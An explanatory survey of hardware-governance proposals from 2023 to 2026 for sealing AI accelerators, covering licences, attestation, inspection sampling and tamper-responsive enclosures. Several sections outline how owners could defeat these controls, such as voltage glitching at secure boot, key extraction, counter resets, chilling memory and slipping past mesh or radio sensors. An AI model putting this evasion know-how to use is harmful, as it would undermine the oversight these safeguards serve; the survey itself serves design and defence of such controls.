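# Secure enclosures for AI accelerators in hardware governance proposals, 2023 to 2026

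## Why a governed AI chip needs physical protection

A secure enclosure is a physical housing meant to reveal, resist or respond to attempts to reach the hardware inside it. Banks and governments have kept cryptographic keys in such housings for decades. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups working on AI governance proposed similar protection for the chips that train and run AI models, so that outsiders could rely on what those chips report about their use, or on limits built into them. Depending on the group, the outsider was a country enforcing its export controls, a domestic regulator or the other party to a treaty. How strong the housing has to be depends a good deal on who is relying on the chip.

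### Chips, boards, trays and racks

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Fast memory sits right beside the processor. The accelerator also needs other parts, including an ordinary processor to give it work and network controllers to link it to other machines. These are on the circuit board around it or elsewhere in the server.

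Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays, which are flat drawers that slide into the rack. Each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, one ordinary processor and two network controllers. Nine switches connect the accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this layout as part of work on flexHEG, a proposed system that joins an auditable monitoring processor to a secure enclosure. Large training runs spread over many racks. Meta, for example, used 16,000 accelerators of an earlier type to train the biggest of its Llama 3 models.

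### A chip that needs a licence

An on-chip mechanism is a function in the chip, its firmware or an attached processor that reports on or restricts how the chip is used. The example below is based on a sketch in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), with details from Petrie and Aarne.

When the chip powers on, it loads its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. The manufacturer signs this code with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored on the chip. In this process, called secure boot, the chip runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection also makes the chip reject firmware older than a version number held in its secure memory, so an owner cannot reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability.

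Once running, the chip can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. It signs with its own secret key, stored in protected memory. A regulator can check the signature remotely and learn that a particular chip started with particular software, without requiring the owner to hand over the model or its training data.

The last piece is the operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down. The chip checks the signature, then compares the expiry date with an internal clock or counts its own operating cycles. A licence can also require a minimum firmware version, which forces the owner to install updates. It can be delivered through any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could use one. The issuer can withhold renewal if, for example, the chip is found with a smuggler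 or the attestations stop arriving. Choosing the renewal interval is hard because a three-month licence lets an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months, while very frequent renewals are a nuisance to every honest operator.

Much of the technology for governing AI chips already exists in some form. CNAS points out that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might be enough to add a simple licence to accelerators already installed, without new hardware. If software and a few keys can do this much, the need for a sealed enclosure has to be explained.

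### The owner as attacker

The scheme is fairly strong against a remote hacker, who has to find a flaw in the code that the manufacturer can then fix with an update. The owner of a governed chip, however, has physical access to the device, along with instruments, time and spare chips to ruin while practising. Each check in the example relies on something physical inside the device, so the owner can try to make a comparison come out wrong, extract a secret key or stop a clock.

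According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot starts with the attacker replacing the firmware. The attacker then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip verifies the firmware's signature. A chip without defences can accept the bad signature and run the forged code. If that code leaves out the licence check, the licence no longer restricts the chip. Designers can defend against this attack by making the chip repeat the important steps several times and compare the results, but not every chip has this defence.

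A key stored on the chip may be well hidden, but to use it the chip must move it along internal wires and hold it in registers. Laboratories can read those wires and registers with fine probes and laser techniques. An owner who extracts the attestation key can send the regulator false reports, with valid signatures, about what software the chip is running.

The owner can also swap or bypass parts. If the licence depends on a count of operations, the owner can try to reset the counter. If a separate component on the board does the monitoring, the owner can try to disconnect it or feed it false readings. Both are harder when the monitoring circuit is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator.

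CNAS found that commercial chip security technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who possesses the hardware. Petrie and Aarne report that in April 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing feature, which protects and attests to work running on its accelerators, was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

Physical attacks are harder to scale than firmware attacks, and the enclosure proposals rely on this difference. Someone who discovers a firmware flaw may be able to exploit it across a whole fleet, but a voltage or probing attack requires labour and equipment for every chip, and some attempts destroy the chip. Whether that effort is prohibitive depends on the attacker's goal. Stealing a model's weights might take a single compromised device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or even millions.

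### Leaving a trace, or disabling the chip

A secure enclosure makes tampering harder by keeping tools away from the hardware. Its designer first has to choose a security boundary, which separates protected hardware from everything outside it. The boundary can enclose a chip, a board, a tray, a rack or a whole building. Attackers can read or alter data that crosses the boundary, so the designer needs to encrypt it.

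An enclosure can be tamper-evident, tamper-responsive, or both. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace of interference that a later inspection can find. Seals and cameras can both provide this evidence, and nuclear inspectors use both. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference as it happens and responds. For example, its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when a drill cuts through it, triggering a circuit inside to erase the keys. A response that makes the accelerator permanently unusable is called self-disablement. The sensors need power even when the accelerator is unplugged, which usually means adding a battery, so a tamper-responsive enclosure is probably slower and more complicated to build than a tamper-evident one.

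Whether evidence of tampering is enough depends on the attacker. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects not to be detected. Petrie and Aarne include in this class AI companies subject to domestic regulation and states that want to appear to comply with a treaty. Their example of corporate cheating is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass tests they should have failed.

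Tamper-evident seals with random inspection suit rules about large amounts of computation much better than they suit the protection of secrets. If a company runs 16,000 accelerators in sealed housings and opens a tenth of them to escape a rule, an inspector who checks 50 at random and can recognise a broken seal has only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 50) of finding all 50 intact. The company would almost certainly be caught, which gives it good reason not to try if it fears a fine or prosecution. But if it opens only 16 housings, the inspector has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one, and the company might report those few devices as lost. Sixteen chips are of little use for a secret training run on the scale of Llama 3, but they are more than enough for stealing a model.

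An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. For example, a state that has agreed by treaty to limit what it trains, and whose accelerators sit in the same sealed housings, could renounce the treaty, send the inspectors home and cut the seals. The broken seals would only reveal tampering that the other parties already knew about, and the state would still have the chips. Refusing to renew the operating licences would not help for long, because the state's technicians could attack the circuits that check them. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state in this position might assign thousands of experts to the attack. For this case they want an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone who breaks into the housing can reach the controls.

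### The precedent: sealed cryptographic modules

Hardware designed to resist tampering by people who have physical possession of it has been on sale since the 1990s. One example is the hardware security module, a card or box that stores cryptographic keys and does the encryption internally, for instance for card payments, so that the keys never have to leave the device. The United States grades such modules under the FIPS 140 standard, and enclosure proposals often cite its top grade, Level 4, as evidence that strong tamper response is achievable.

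*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current edition of the FIPS 140 standard, known as FIPS 140-3. Federal agencies must follow it when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. A summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) gives the physical requirements at each level, somewhat simplified here.

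| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Opaque covering or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; detection and response for covers and doors; protection against direct probing; protection against, or testing under, abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole envelope; built-in protection against abnormal conditions; protection against deliberately induced faults |

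The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the one that matters for AI chips. At Level 3, an attacker who avoids the covers and drills through a side wall may not trigger any tamper response. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. The response is to immediately erase the module's unprotected secrets. Level 4 fault protection also covers attacks like the voltage attack on secure boot. According to atsec (2024), the 2019 edition, FIPS 140-3, added this protection, so a Level 4 certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 is weaker evidence that a module resists such attacks.

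Much of the precedent rests on older certificates. IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach Level 4, under the original FIPS 140-1. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, or abnormal voltage or temperature. A recent successor, the IBM 4770, holds an overall Level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). The certificate has a sunset date of 21 September 2026 because NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list that month. The move does not make the hardware any weaker, and agencies may keep buying and using modules on that list for existing systems.

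The US standard FIPS 140-3 takes most of its technical requirements from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has since replaced that edition. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition by date, but also provides that the latest edition of a referenced document applies.

Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state, because their makers publish little about the defences. Researchers did extract a key from the old 4758, but they did so by exploiting its software, without attacking the housing. Some payment hardware is certified at a lower level. Utimaco's Atalla AT1000, which the company describes in *u.trust GP HSM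 Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* as the first payment module certified under FIPS 140-3, is at Level 3.

This precedent comes from a different situation. The owner of a payment module wants the seal to hold because the keys inside protect the owner's money, whereas the owner of a governed accelerator may want it to fail. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the attackers its standard addresses. It makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is sufficient, and warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure. This arrangement does not suit a case in which the operator is the attacker. The response to tampering must also differ, because erasing its keys makes a stolen payment module worthless to the thief, but an accelerator without its keys may still be able to multiply matrices, which is all an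 overt adversary needs from it. Accelerator boards are also larger and hotter than cryptographic cards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware for AI computing as an unsolved problem.

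## 2023 to January 2024: from inspected chips to hardened security modules

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for a government to check whether a company or another government had broken a rule on training large AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.) The scheme relies on records kept by the chips and on inspectors who examine a random sample of those chips. Tampering matters because it could falsify the records, but a sealed housing plays only a small part in the scheme.

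A large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside what its chips are computing. A training run for a harmless product and one for a criminal tool use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long and in what configuration it runs. A rule could, for example, cap the computation used to train a model or exclude training data that contains code for exploiting security flaws. Shavit assumes a covert adversary, either a company under domestic oversight or a state under an international agreement.

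### Snapshots and transcripts

Large models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split the weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, across many chips. Each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model throughout the training run. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware occasionally pauses the chip briefly and copies this piece to storage that the owner controls. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that practically no other data could produce, and writes it to memory on the chip that only the firmware can change. The pauses come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one.

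Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. Whoever runs the server could then stop the chip by withholding the acknowledgement. This makes the arrangement close to an operating licence, although Shavit describes the framework as non-coercive.

An inspector can't tell from a hash how a model was trained, so the developer must also keep a transcript of every training run. It contains the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. When an inspector finds a hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The inspector then reruns a few stretches of the training, each from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones. An exact match is unlikely because of small variations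 in how the hardware computes. To protect trade secrets, the rerun happens on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and until then the developer hands over only hashes.

Checking transcripts is probably the least settled part of the scheme. The method adapts proof of learning, a 2021 technique that lets developers prove they trained a particular model, but researchers had already found ways to fake those proofs. A forger in Shavit's setting has further advantages, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. The paper leaves a provably secure method as an open problem and offers partial defences. For instance, the chip could log a hash of the training data and settings before the run starts, when no snapshot exists yet, so the developer could not invent a transcript to fit one.

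Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer, which efficient AI training requires. An international group of governments could watch their production lines, follow each chip to its buyer and keep a register of owners. But hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Firmware also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the scheme could show only that no forbidden training had happened on the rest.

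### How many chips to inspect

The inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit gives a formula for the sample size. In one of the paper's cases, an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators and spreads a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations over a year. If the chips work at full speed, the run occupies about 314 of them, or 0.314 per cent.

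If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of logging at least one snapshot in a 30-day monitoring period. The probability that a randomly chosen chip was in the run and logged a snapshot of it is 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, the inspectors need to sample n chips, where (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ is at most 0.1. That requires 771 inspections over the year, fewer than one chip in a hundred.

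Smaller runs are much harder to find. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about a thirtieth as much computation, and catching a run of that size in the same stock of chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Spreading a run over a longer period so that it needs fewer chips helps a cheat very little, because inspectors then have more chances to sample each chip. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit at half the size of the smallest run it wants to catch.

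Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for nuclear sites in 2021.

### The assumption about tampering

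An inspector could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing sensitive storage. The inspector would compare each chip's serial number with the register, collect the hashes and then look for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the signature checks on firmware. The scheme therefore relies on inspectors detecting the tampering afterwards. Shavit says most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways an owner could hardly hide from an inspector, especially if the chip comes in tamper-evident packaging. The packaging is a supplement, and the paper contains no design for it.

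How far this assumption holds depends on the attack. Someone who cuts into a chip to reach its wiring will probably leave marks. But the voltage attack on secure boot works through the power supply, and any marks may be on the circuit board rather than the chip. Shavit also asks designers to protect keys against side-channel attacks, which recover a key from physical signals such as the time a calculation takes. These attacks need not damage anything. An owner who stole a key this way could forge signed logs and still pass a physical inspection, so the electronics would have to resist such attacks without relying on the packaging.

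The scheme also cannot stop an owner who openly refuses to take part. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and leaves the response to governments. That fits the paper's purpose of letting companies and states that want an agreement show one another that they are keeping it.

### Export controls and the security module

The buyer of a smuggled chip has made no such agreement. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the restrictions on selling AI chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also asked for comments by 18 December on technical solutions that might exempt some chips from the restrictions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, welcomed the request and used its reply to introduce its own project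 on on-chip governance. Two longer studies of the subject appeared in January 2024, one from CNAS and one from the research institute RAND.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS report in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They considered export control the most promising early use of on-chip mechanisms. Rules that distinguished between buyers might let the government drop some of its blanket bans, which reduce US chip firms' sales. They saw international agreements on AI training, Shavit's main interest, as a later application.

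The CNAS design centres on a hardened security module, a protected component on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the firmware and software are valid and up to date, and that the chip has a current operating licence if the rules require one. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. Once the chip is running, its approved firmware can enforce limits on use and produce attestations.

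The module acts much sooner than Shavit's logging because it can stop a chip without waiting for an inspector. This is useful if nobody knows where the chip is. But the module also becomes the obvious target, and an owner who gets past it has a working accelerator with no restrictions.

### Three kinds of owner, and protection in stages

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and ties the defence a chip needs to the context. "Adversary" here means anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. In a minimally adversarial context, the owner has little reason to make a serious attempt, so existing security features with suitable firmware may be enough. Against a covert adversary, tamper evidence and inspections are useful, while in an openly adversarial context the hardware itself has to withstand the attack.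 (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the series that includes Petrie and Aarne's report, later used four threat scenarios.)

The plan would introduce the technology in roughly the same order. Chip firms would start with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. CNAS saw this as an extra precaution for sales that would go ahead anyway to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident devices would come next. CNAS thought these were promising, relatively feasible, and sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards "tamper-proofing" to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS expected physical security to be the main technical difficulty, but thought leading firms could manage it in 18 months to four years.

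Tamper evidence is poorly suited to smuggling, however, because a seal is useful only if someone inspects it, and a smuggled chip is likely to be somewhere US inspectors cannot go. The middle stage therefore suits chips that a known buyer has imported legally and agreed to show on request. Once a chip has disappeared, enforcement depends on the licence, and an owner who has already broken the law has no reason to avoid leaving marks while attacking it. Export enforcement against smugglers seems to need the last stage of the plan more than the middle one.

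CNAS wanted the government to trust the chips only as far as their security justified. The Commerce Department could grant export licences for different regions according to the security features on the device, while government programmes paid outside researchers to find flaws. CNAS suggested starting in the near term with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips. It also argued that chip firms should install the mechanisms before anyone had decided to use them, because adding hardware takes years and policy may have to change faster.

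The firms that design AI chips would have to do most of the development. To encourage them, CNAS proposed that the government promise access to export markets to firms that built specified security features. For instance, the government might relax its licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China. This would require no public money, and firms had a reason to accept because they had lost sales to export controls.

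Enclosures were an exception, because CNAS thought academic and commercial hardware security laboratories could develop specialised "tamper-proof enclosures" for chip firms to integrate later. It argued that outside work is most useful for technology that the whole industry could standardise. Under its proposal, NIST would help fund the research and write common standards. An enclosure may also be easier to develop without access to a firm's secret designs than a circuit inside the chip, although its makers would still need to know about the chip's power, heat and connections.

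The report describes these enclosures as housings that prevent anyone from modifying the chip "without compromising its operation". Taken literally, this means that modifying the chip would impair it, which is close to self-disablement. CNAS recommended research on the enclosures to support the security module.

### RAND's two limits

RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways to limit what buyers can do with US-designed chips: offline licensing and the fixed set. Part of the paper's subtitle comes from the government's request for technical solutions.

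Offline licensing is a form of operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down. Counting computation suits a rule about the size of a training run better than counting days does. At the speed Shavit assumed for an H100, 90 days of continuous work is about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand chips with one such allowance each could perform 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in total, not quite enough for the forbidden run in the sampling example. The regulator could see how much computation it had released without learning what the owner did with it.

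The count has to be accurate, but the owner has physical possession of the counter. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) argued in April that a firmware update might add a basic version of the licence to existing chips within a year, if they already had certain fairly common security features. Better-protected hardware could follow later. Much as in the CNAS plan, a licence that works against most owners would come before one that can resist a determined physical attack.

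In a fixed set, the manufacturer sells accelerators in groups, and each chip makes fast connections only within its own group. Training a large model requires accelerators to exchange huge amounts of data, and the hardware for doing this quickly is one of the main differences between data-centre chips and consumer ones. Shavit gives the H100 a communication speed of 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. A buyer of fixed sets can do smaller jobs at full speed but cannot easily combine many groups into a large training cluster. The limit does not expire, so nobody has to issue renewals. Shavit had mentioned a similar limit as a way to exempt small research users from logging, but left open how an inspector would confirm which chips an owner had connected.

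The owner of a fixed set can try to get around its restriction without tampering with the hardware, by training over slow connections. Researchers had already suggested that large-scale training of this kind might be possible, although Shavit noted substantial penalties in cost and speed. If those penalties shrink, a fixed set restricts the owner less, however well a housing protects the chips. An owner might also attack the hardware, by trying to extract the keys that chips use to identify other members of their group or to alter the circuits that enforce the limit. Attacking a few devices would gain little, because the owner needs a large number of connected chips.

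Both mechanisms need some protection against the owner. In a blog post on the RAND and CNAS reports, struct (2024) describes their common approach as a separate processor that has tamper-detection seals and can wipe itself. struct compares this to digital rights management, which publishers use to control copies of films and games. Wiping stops the owner only if the accelerator cannot run without that processor.

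Later work was cautious about how ready the two mechanisms were. Drawing on a workshop of specialists from several fields, O'Gara and colleagues listed open questions about implementation and called for more research to make the mechanisms robust and scalable. They also considered protection against attackers as capable as states. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed using fixed sets and offline licences for export control. It recommended tamper resistance for every mechanism it covered, but warned that some might need years of development and therefore suggested giving firms extra time to comply.

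### Attacker, protection and function compared

| Proposal | Attacker | Physical protection | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A company or state acting as a covert adversary | Inspection for damage, with tamper-evident packaging as an aid | Logs snapshots of model weights |
| CNAS | Owners in minimally, covertly or openly adversarial contexts | Existing features first, then tamper evidence, then tamper-proofing | Stops without valid firmware, software or, where required, a licence |
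| Kulp and colleagues | A buyer who would put exported chips to prohibited uses | Tamper-detection seals and a processor that wipes itself, in struct's summary | Stops or slows without a licence, or connects at full speed only within its set |

The physical protection has to last longer in some designs than in others. Suppose a buyer links several thousand accelerators for a forbidden training run. Under Shavit's scheme the run goes ahead, and any packaging only has to preserve signs of tampering until an inspector arrives. With the CNAS module, the run stops when the licence lapses, unless the buyer has found a way past the module. A fixed set should prevent the buyer from linking that many chips at full speed. But a module or a fixed set has to keep working for as long as the chip is worth using, even if the owner keeps attacking it and no inspector ever sees it.

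## August 2024: an accelerator sealed with its own compliance processor

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, addresses the hardest of these cases from the outset, that of an owner who keeps attacking the chip where no inspector will ever see it. It proposes accelerators that check their own compliance with agreed rules. Its first requirement is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable. CNAS had left this kind of protection to later generations of chips.

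The memo argues for such a high standard because breaking a rule could lead to a catastrophe, and a penalty afterwards would be of little use. It also argues that governments will worry mainly about who gets ahead as long as they suspect that a rival could break the rule. It concludes that the chips should make violations technically impossible. Such chips would need no central register or human inspections, which the memo presents as an advantage. But inspections made tamper evidence useful in Shavit's scheme, and without them the chip and its housing must prevent violations by themselves.

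The memo is brief and mostly lists candidate technologies. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report dated 23 August 2024, develops a design. Petrie and Aarne wrote it with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its security goal is less strict than the memo's. Ideally, nobody could get round the rules even with physical access, but it would be enough to make doing so too expensive per device to be worthwhile. The report also suggests random inspections for extra assurance.

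### Inside the housing

The design puts one accelerator, its memory and its other components in a housing with a guarantee processor, a separate general-purpose chip that monitors the accelerator and checks compliance with the rules. The 2024 documents call this chip the secure or compliance processor. All traffic to and from the accelerator passes through an interlock, a component that lets the guarantee processor observe, encrypt or block it.

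The interlock could, for example, enforce a limit on the size of training runs. In a large run, each accelerator computes intermediate results and sends them to others. The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result, recording how much computation went into it, and the next processor adds its own share. If combining several results would push the total over the limit, the processor blocks the operation. Encryption and signatures prevent the owner from reading or altering the traffic between housings. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting a byte takes about 60 operations. At the H100's 900 gigabytes a second, encryption would therefore take 5.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

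The guarantee processor can respond to a rule violation by blocking the chip's communications or throttling its power, neither of which does lasting damage. Only breaking into the housing sets off the destructive response. New rules need signatures from an agreed number of parties, so no government could impose them alone.

The housing is necessary because the guarantee processor and the accelerator are separate chips joined by wires. An owner who reached those wires could try to bypass the processor and send inputs directly to the accelerator. Owners could also evade the rules without tampering with the hardware. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a model made of several networks that each handle some of the inputs and barely communicate. An owner could train each network as if it were a separate, smaller model, and the guarantee processors would have no straightforward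 way to detect this. The remedy for this kind of evasion is to update the processors with a better rule.

### Detecting a drill

A technician working for the owner who drilled towards the wires would first meet a conductive mesh in the wall of the housing. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a mesh protects one of IBM's cryptographic cards. A flexible polymer sheet wraps the whole module and carries printed tracks on four layers, with at most 0.3 millimetres between tracks on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks' resistance. The track layout differs from card to card, so an attacker who has mapped one mesh cannot simply reuse the map on another.

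The width of the tracks determines how small a hole the mesh can detect. One gapless two-layer pattern is guaranteed to detect any drill at least twice as wide as its tracks. A payment-industry standard specifies tracks about 0.15 millimetres wide, so the pattern would detect drills of about 0.3 millimetres or more. A thinner drill might pass undetected, but Immler and colleagues consider such a small hole impractical for opening a chip's package several millimetres below.

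The electronics can also measure capacitance, which is how much charge conductors hold at a given voltage. A nearby object changes the capacitance, so a capacitive sensor can in principle detect a tool before it cuts anything. Petrie and colleagues list both methods without choosing between them.

They also suggest sensing the interior by radio, which the memo had listed too. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly signals travelled between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz. Radio waves bounce around the interior, and a foreign object changes the pattern. If a is the strength at one frequency now and b the strength in the original reference measurement, the deviation at that frequency is

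1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

The deviation at each frequency is zero if the signal has not changed and 0.2 if it has halved. The system averages the deviations across the frequencies and raises the alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

Staat and colleagues tested this on a running Dell server for ten days, while a robot pushed a one-millimetre-thick metal needle 40 millimetres into holes in the lid. Fans and changing temperatures also disturb the signal, so the researchers ignored the least stable 30 per cent of the frequencies. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than five dollars each.

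The method is somewhat weaker than those figures suggest. The 117 holes were in the part of the server that the radio waves covered well, and nearly all of the other 53 usable holes were outside it. An attacker needs only one blind spot, although more antennas could cover it. The robot used only metal needles, and Staat and colleagues point out that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. Each measurement took 0.25 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips. Petrie and Aarne expected active sensing to respond in closer to a millisecond, so the radio method would need to become much faster. Staat and colleagues had not tried to achieve that speed.

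The 2021 experiment also assumed that an attacker could not predict how tampering would change the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption because a determined attacker might build a copy of the device or simulate it, and then inject a false signal. An owner of thousands of identical accelerators would already have many copies to test on. The paper adds a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. The system changes the panel's setting unpredictably, so an attacker who does not know the setting cannot work out what signal to fake.

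Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact. Light sensors can detect a hole in the opaque housing, and voltage sensors can detect the voltage attack on secure boot. Temperature sensors can detect chilling, which makes memory keep its contents longer after the power is cut and can save a key from erasure. Petrie and colleagues add sensors for lasers and radiation. They also want several sensors to be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at one point.

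### Loss of power

An owner who cannot get past the sensors could try to cut their power. Petrie and colleagues therefore include a battery, which could sit outside the housing to make it easier to replace, and treat the loss of battery power as tampering. Staat and colleagues apply the same rule to their radio system, because after even a short interruption nobody can be sure the monitoring circuit is still the original.

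Cryptographic cards have long worked like this. IBM warns owners of its older 4764 card that incorrectly removing the batteries triggers the tamper sensors and destroys the certified keys the card needs to operate. IBM also warns that storing or shipping the card outside its environmental limits can make it permanently inoperable.

Under this rule, the response has to work just when the power has run out. In the interim report, small capacitors near the fuses store enough energy for a last pulse. The memo suggests a circuit that uses power to prevent ignition, so the destructive charge goes off when the power fails. With either design, a sealed accelerator could not be stored in a warehouse with a flat battery. One of the memo's suggestions is to supply power throughout shipment, as is done for refrigerated freight.

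Cards with a mesh are already awkward to ship. Immler and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must arm the monitoring circuit at the factory, so it is active during transport, when vibration and extreme temperatures are more likely to cause false alarms. Sellers typically send the cards by priority freight in insulated boxes with gel packs. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, also argue that a circuit designed to use very little battery power is badly suited to sensitive measurements. They prefer battery-free enclosures based on physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from the housing's irregularities. Petrie and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that secure enclosures have a long history, but do not discuss its objection to batteries.

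### Ways to disable the accelerator

Once the alarm goes off, the housing has to erase the secrets on both chips and ruin the accelerator before the attacker can disable the rules. Petrie and colleagues looked for methods that are easy to manufacture, hard for an attacker to switch off and free of serious new safety hazards, and they concentrated on antifuses. An antifuse starts out disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. Designers would scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and change circuits such as the multipliers so they stop working once the nearby antifuses are set. To restore the accelerator, an attacker would have to undo a large number of microscopic connections.

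Antifuses bring no fire or explosion hazard, but they need a redesigned chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated in 2025 that getting hardware changes into all the leading accelerators might take one to four years. As of 2024, nobody had designed the specific circuits, and the interim report leaves open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, could repair antifuses quickly. Dalrymple's February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, described a variant in which a breached chip should "fail bricked". It buries electrically programmable fuses between layers of physically unclonable functions, which generate the keys for decrypting the chip's memory. Digging down to the fuses would probably destroy the keys.

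Nanothermite, the memo's example, is a reactive material that gives off intense heat very quickly. A manufacturer could add it when packaging the chip, so the circuits would not need to change. Nanothermite would leave no doubt that the chip no longer worked, and it might make the design harder to copy. However, every accelerator would contain a material that can ignite. The interim report warns of more complicated manufacturing and of safety problems if the design is poor. With the memo's fail-safe, a flat battery would set off the nanothermite, possibly in a lorry or a warehouse. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne still described the approach as more experimental than the alternatives.

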